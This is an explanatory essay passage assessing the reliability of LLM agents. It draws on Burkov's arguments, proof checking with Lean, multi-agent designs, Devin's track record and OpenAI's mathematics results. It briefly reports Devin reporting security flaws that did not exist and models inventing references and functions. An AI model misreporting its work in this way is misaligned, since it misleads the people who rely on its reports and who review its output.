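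Burkov gave Krohn an example of error rates that nobody would tolerate in a finished product: 30%, 25% and 40% in three components. If the errors are independent, all three components are right only about 32% of the time. Replacing the worst component with a model that is 99% accurate raises the overall accuracy to 52%, and bringing all three to 99% raises it to 97%. Even at 99%, a chain of ten components would fail about one time in ten, so the last two steps of the procedure still matter.

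The fourth step raises what Nevala called the expert paradox, that people must already know a subject to notice when an LLM is making things up. Burkov accepts this and says experts benefit most. An experienced programmer will see that the model has patched over a fault and tell it to find the cause. A beginner who accepts the patches may end up with an application so poorly built that it is easier to rewrite than to improve. He still thinks non-experts gain something, since few of them can phone a professor and they would often get no answer otherwise.

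The procedure suits software whose decision points are known in advance. An agent that chooses its own next action has no fixed list of components to measure and replace. Following Burkov's advice therefore means giving up much of what makes an agent attractive and building a conventional program with a few learned parts.

### The chatbot that fills in templates

Burkov's chatbot for TalentNeuron takes this approach furthest. It answers questions about the labour market, such as the average salary of a nurse in San Francisco, in four stages:

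1. An LLM converts the question into a structured request with an occupation and a location.
2. Other software matches each item to an entry in the company's own lists. For example, "JS" becomes the entry for JavaScript.
3. The chatbot displays these entries as labels, so that the user can see how it has read the question.
4. An ordinary program fetches the figure from the company's database and puts it into a sentence written in advance, "the average salary for a nurse in San Francisco is", followed by the number.

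The LLM is there "to understand, but not to inform", as Burkov put it, so it cannot invent a salary. He calls this zero hallucination, but he does not claim that the system makes no errors. The LLM may misread the question, and the user then has to notice the wrong label. If someone asks about part-time nurses and the system has no entry for part-time work, every label may look right even though the answer covers all nurses. The figure itself can also be wrong if the collected advertisements do not reflect the real market, though the company's ordinary website would then show the same figure.

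The design works because TalentNeuron operates in a closed domain, where its developers can list the possible questions and answers in advance. Burkov says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cannot write templates for everything people might ask their chatbots. But an agent could still use the third stage. If a hotel-booking agent misread 4 March as 4 May, a label showing the date before payment would give the user a chance to stop the booking.

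### Two keys

Burkov told Krohn that a system fit to sell should be as reliable as one made of people. He added that people are unreliable too, which is why some secure doors have two keys that must be turned at the same moment, too far apart for one person to turn both. He considers LLM agents far less reliable than a person, so he called building multi-agent systems from them "a recipe for disaster".

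The two keys show that unreliable parts can make a reliable system. If each guard would wrongly turn a key once in a hundred occasions, and their mistakes are independent, both will do so together once in ten thousand. Two copies of one LLM reading the same misleading document are much less independent, so the second key may add little. A person, a test suite or a database makes a better second guard. But either guard can also wrongly refuse, and if each does so independently 5% of the time, the door stays shut on nearly 10% of the occasions when it should open.

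Burkov gave no measurements of how reliable people are at the jobs he has in mind, but he did point to one difference, that people have some sense of what they don't know. Someone who knows little astronomy will chat about galaxies but refer a serious question to a specialist. Employers can also fire people who make terrible mistakes. Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, describes agents doing things that would get a person fired immediately, and jokes about responding by starting a thousand more agents.

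The joke makes sense where checking is quick. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, an agent gets it wrong 20% of the time, and a person can reliably check the work in five minutes. Checking every result and redoing the failures by hand takes an average of 17 minutes per task, so the agent saves nearly three-quarters of the time, even though no one would keep it on as an employee. If checking takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 62 minutes, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

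Burkov reasons similarly about his own use of LLMs. He told Nevala that he asks how much it would matter if he blindly trusted a wrong answer. For basic questions he guessed that 80 or 90% of answers are reliable, and he often finds that good enough, since people are "slightly wrong" about many things and live with it. An agent that is sometimes wrong is therefore unfit only where its mistakes are expensive and hard to catch in time. The tractor part would be such a case if the company couldn't find out that it doesn't fit until it was delivered and someone tried it.

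## Agent builders' replies and the record to December 2026

The agent builders who answered criticisms like Burkov's argued that agents can be useful even though LLMs make errors. Their usual reason was that something outside the model can catch an error before it does harm. None of the replies below mentions Burkov. They respond to the same complaints from other people, or draw on what the builders learned from their own failures.

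### A theorem with a gap in it

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Varin Sikka of Stanford University and Vishal Sikka of the AI company Vianai Systems try to prove that LLM agents can neither carry out tasks above a certain complexity nor verify that another agent has done so. Their argument supports Burkov's side, but he blames missing training data, whereas they blame a shortage of computation.

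Before it generates a token, an LLM compares every token in its input with every other. If the input has N tokens and the model turns each into a list of d numbers, this takes about N² × d operations, whatever the task. The Sikkas ran a small Llama model on inputs of 17 tokens, and it always performed 109,243,372,873 operations, whether it was asked to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. Some tasks need more steps than the model performs. For example, multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. According to the Sikkas' theorem, an LLM will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that needs n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than N.

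But N² × d is roughly the computation needed for one token. A model that writes out its working does more computation with each added token, so a long enough answer can include all the steps. The Sikkas doubt that this solves the problem for reasoning models, which can write far fewer tokens than many tasks would need. They are right about very large tasks, but the limit then depends on how many tokens somebody will pay for. An agent also has an easier option. For example, it can write a short program to multiply two tables, each with a thousand rows and columns, and an ordinary processor will do the billion multiplications.

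Their argument about checking has a similar weakness. An agent would have to compare a route through 20 cities with about 10^17 others to confirm by brute force that it is the shortest. But a delivery company may only want to know whether the new route is shorter than its present one, which it can check by adding up 20 distances.

The Sikkas also say that checking a task of n³ steps generally takes at least n³ steps. Their own example of multiplying tables is an exception. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test whether a table C is the product of A and B. Pick a random column r of zeros and ones, and see whether

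A(Br) = Cr

Multiplying a table by a column takes only n² steps. A wrong C passes with one random column at most half the time, so its chance of passing with twenty is less than one in a million.

The Sikkas concede much of this in their discussion. They say their result concerns individual LLMs, that people are developing composite systems to get around it, and that several LLMs together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". An agent is already a composite system, because ordinary software carries out its actions.

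### Proof checkers and crashing programs

The strictest outside check comes from mathematics. Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, lets people write proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this lets mathematicians build on work by people they have never met, without checking it all by hand.

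The same arrangement works when the stranger is an LLM. The model may invent a theorem and use it in a proof, but the kernel will reject the proof, and the model can try again. The AI company Harmonic uses Lean this way in its mathematical system, Aristotle. According to Lean's news page, by January 2026 people working with AI had also produced Lean-checked proofs of previously open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

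Checking proofs with Lean's kernel is the best answer to the second step of Burkov's argument, that a model cannot detect its own errors. The kernel checks the proof instead, and it shares none of the model's blind spots. Someone must still read the statement that the model has proved, because if the model mistranslates a conjecture into Lean, the kernel may accept a valid proof of something else.

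Lean can check software too. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a file compression library, into Lean and then proved that the new code was correct for every possible input, whereas a test suite could have tried only some of them. But the method requires an exact definition of "correct", and nobody can write one for deciding whether a slightly different material will do in a tractor part.

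Running an ordinary program provides a weaker check with no extra work. Programmers often complain that an LLM has invented a function or a whole software library. The programmer Simon Willison replies in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025) that such code fails as soon as anyone runs it. An agent that runs its own code receives the error message and can usually correct the call. Willison worries more about code that runs but does the wrong thing, such as a payroll program that leaves out overtime. He thinks neither careful reading nor automated tests can prove a program right, so somebody has to use it to check that it works.

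Willison also recommends choosing older libraries, because models are more likely to know them, and pasting in a few dozen lines of example code for anything unfamiliar. The first tip reflects the limit of training data that Burkov describes, and the second is an easy way to work around that limit.

The programmer Steve Yegge went further and changed his software to fit the agents' errors. Coding agents operate his tool, Beads, by typing commands. Yegge watched which nonexistent commands they tried and then created them, until "nearly every guess by an agent is now correct", as Willison quotes him. This only works for someone who controls the software, and it can't fix an error such as booking a hotel room that doesn't exist.

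An invented fact in a report or news article doesn't cause a crash that would expose it. Willison records two cases in which professionals missed such inventions. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a $440,000 report that was written with the help of AI and contained false references. In May 2026 *The New York Times* corrected an article containing an AI tool's summary of a Canadian politician's views, which the tool had presented as a quotation.

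Neither case involved an autonomous agent, but both are relevant to Burkov's advice to have an expert review the output. Reviewers may become less careful as errors become rarer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) similarly warns that people who trust AI more are less likely to catch its serious mistakes.

### One agent or several

Two companies gave conflicting replies to Burkov's objection to groups of agents. In June 2025 Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, published an article called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Floyd, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, quotes the article's claim that in 2025 having several agents work together "only results in fragile systems". At almost the same time, Anthropic described its own multi-agent system and reported that it worked very well.

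Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, explained the company's objection to multi-agent systems in *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl, 2025). Suppose a main agent has to copy the game Flappy Bird, and asks one agent to build the background and another to draw the bird. The first may produce scenery that looks like Super Mario, and the second a bird from some other game. The parts don't match because each agent filled in details that its instructions left out, not because either made anything up.

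Yan's remedy was to have agents work one after another, each with the full record of what the earlier ones had read and done. On long jobs, that record becomes too long for a model to take as input, so Cognition trained another model to pick out the important parts.

Willison (2025), in *How we built our multi-agent research system*, quotes at length Anthropic's account of its research system and says the account ended his own scepticism. A lead agent plans the work and starts three to five others, which search the web at the same time and report back. On Anthropic's internal test, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent. For example, it could list the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 share index, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

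The team also used far more computing, which may account for some of the gain. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. When Kim and colleagues gave single agents and teams the same computing budget, the best kind of team beat the single agent at web research by only three points.

LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* (2025) reconciles the two companies' views by distinguishing reading from writing. Two agents can read the same web page without interfering with each other, but they may make conflicting changes if they edit the same program.

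Cognition reached much the same view. In spring 2026 it announced that "a narrower class" of multi-agent system now worked, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) reports that after Devin writes code, a separate agent reviews it without having seen any of the earlier work. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed change to a program), and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition thinks starting fresh helps because models make worse decisions when their input is long.

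So an agent can usefully check another of the same kind. But the figures exclude bugs that both agents missed, and they imply that Devin's code contained more than one severe bug per pull request before the review. Cognition also calls loose networks of agents that negotiate with each other "mostly a distraction". Burkov had said that designers of multi-agent systems need complete control over every agent. Cognition gets some of that control by allowing only one agent to write.

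### Devin's record

Burkov made his fullest statements on agents in interviews in 2025, so they do not show whether events in 2026 changed his mind. The interviews include claims that others can check. In April 2025 he said that Devin solved about 25% of its tasks and that he had not seen anyone use it in production, meaning for software a business depends on.

Users' tests from that winter were even less favourable. Tuliren, an engineer at Liquid AI, gave Devin ten tasks on a chat application (*Testing Devin*, 2024). For $212, it fully succeeded at only the simplest task and partly at one other. In January 2025 a team at Answer.AI reported three successes, fourteen failures and three inconclusive results in twenty tasks (*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, 2025). As in the third step of Burkov's argument, the team could not predict which tasks would work, since some that resembled Devin's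 early successes failed.

Hallucination does not explain most of those failures. The Answer.AI team noted that Devin made things up in only three of the seventeen tasks that did not succeed. It assumed features that a hosting service does not have, used parts of a programming interface that did not exist, and reported security flaws that were not there. In other tasks, it wrote needlessly complicated code, got stuck on the layout of a web page, or looked for a fault only where the user had suggested.

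At least three of the fourteen failures involved nbdev, a programming tool that Answer.AI relies on. Devin could not work with nbdev even though the team had supplied plenty of documentation. This fits Burkov's expectation that agents will struggle with a company's own systems, and that giving them the right documents may not be enough.

Burkov's remark about production use was already doubtful when he made it. That month, Tuliren (2025), in *Thoughts on Devin after four months*, compared using Devin to giving each engineer three to five interns. Devin still failed when tasks became slightly more complex, and an engineer had to finish its work, but Tuliren had begun paying $500 a month to use it on personal projects as well.

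Large companies later adopted Devin. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* names Goldman Sachs, Santander and Nubank as customers, and says that users merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. One bank had to convert hundreds of thousands of files from an old data system. Devin took three or four hours per file, compared with thirty or forty for a human engineer.

An outside count gives a similar rate. Amplifying's *Devin*, a page that tracks the agent's public work, shows that users merged 58,822 of the 83,590 pull requests it opened between 24 August and 18 October 2026, or 70.4%. That is much higher than 25%, but the two numbers measure different things. By 2026 users had learned which jobs to give Devin. A pull request may also cover only part of a job, and a merged change can be wrong.

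The figures also don't measure how closely people supervised the work. In Amplifying's sample, someone other than the author had left a review on 18.3% of the merged pull requests. The share was 51.6% in projects that belonged to companies or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The people who merged pull requests without such a review may or may not have read them carefully.

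Cognition itself does not recommend leaving Devin unsupervised. It says in its review that Devin does best on jobs that have clear requirements and easily verified results, and that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Devin does worse if the user changes the requirements halfway through, and it cannot take an ambiguous project from start to finish on its own judgement. These weaknesses are not hallucinations either, since a model that never stated a falsehood could still build the wrong thing from a vague request.

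### Problems that nobody had solved

LLMs have done far better at mathematical research than they should if they do well only at tasks that resemble their training data, since the answers to research problems cannot be in that data. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI published proofs in Lean and put the cost at under $2,000 a problem. Willison pointed out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that money on without success.

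In a much larger release on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. The model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them.

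A 9% success rate would make an agent that orders parts worthless, but it is a great success in mathematics, where a failed attempt uses some computing time and harms nobody, provided that someone can tell it has failed. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, found that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer could check, which leaves about 400 for people to check by other means. A wrong sign is a slip that mathematicians also make, but a proof checker would catch it.

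These results contradict the simplest version of Burkov's claim about training data. A model can sometimes derive a new theorem that is absent from its training data from material that is present. Developers can also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, as DeepSeek did with R1. Reasoning does not help with facts such as a stranger's birthday or the material in a supplier's tractor part, which an agent has to look up.
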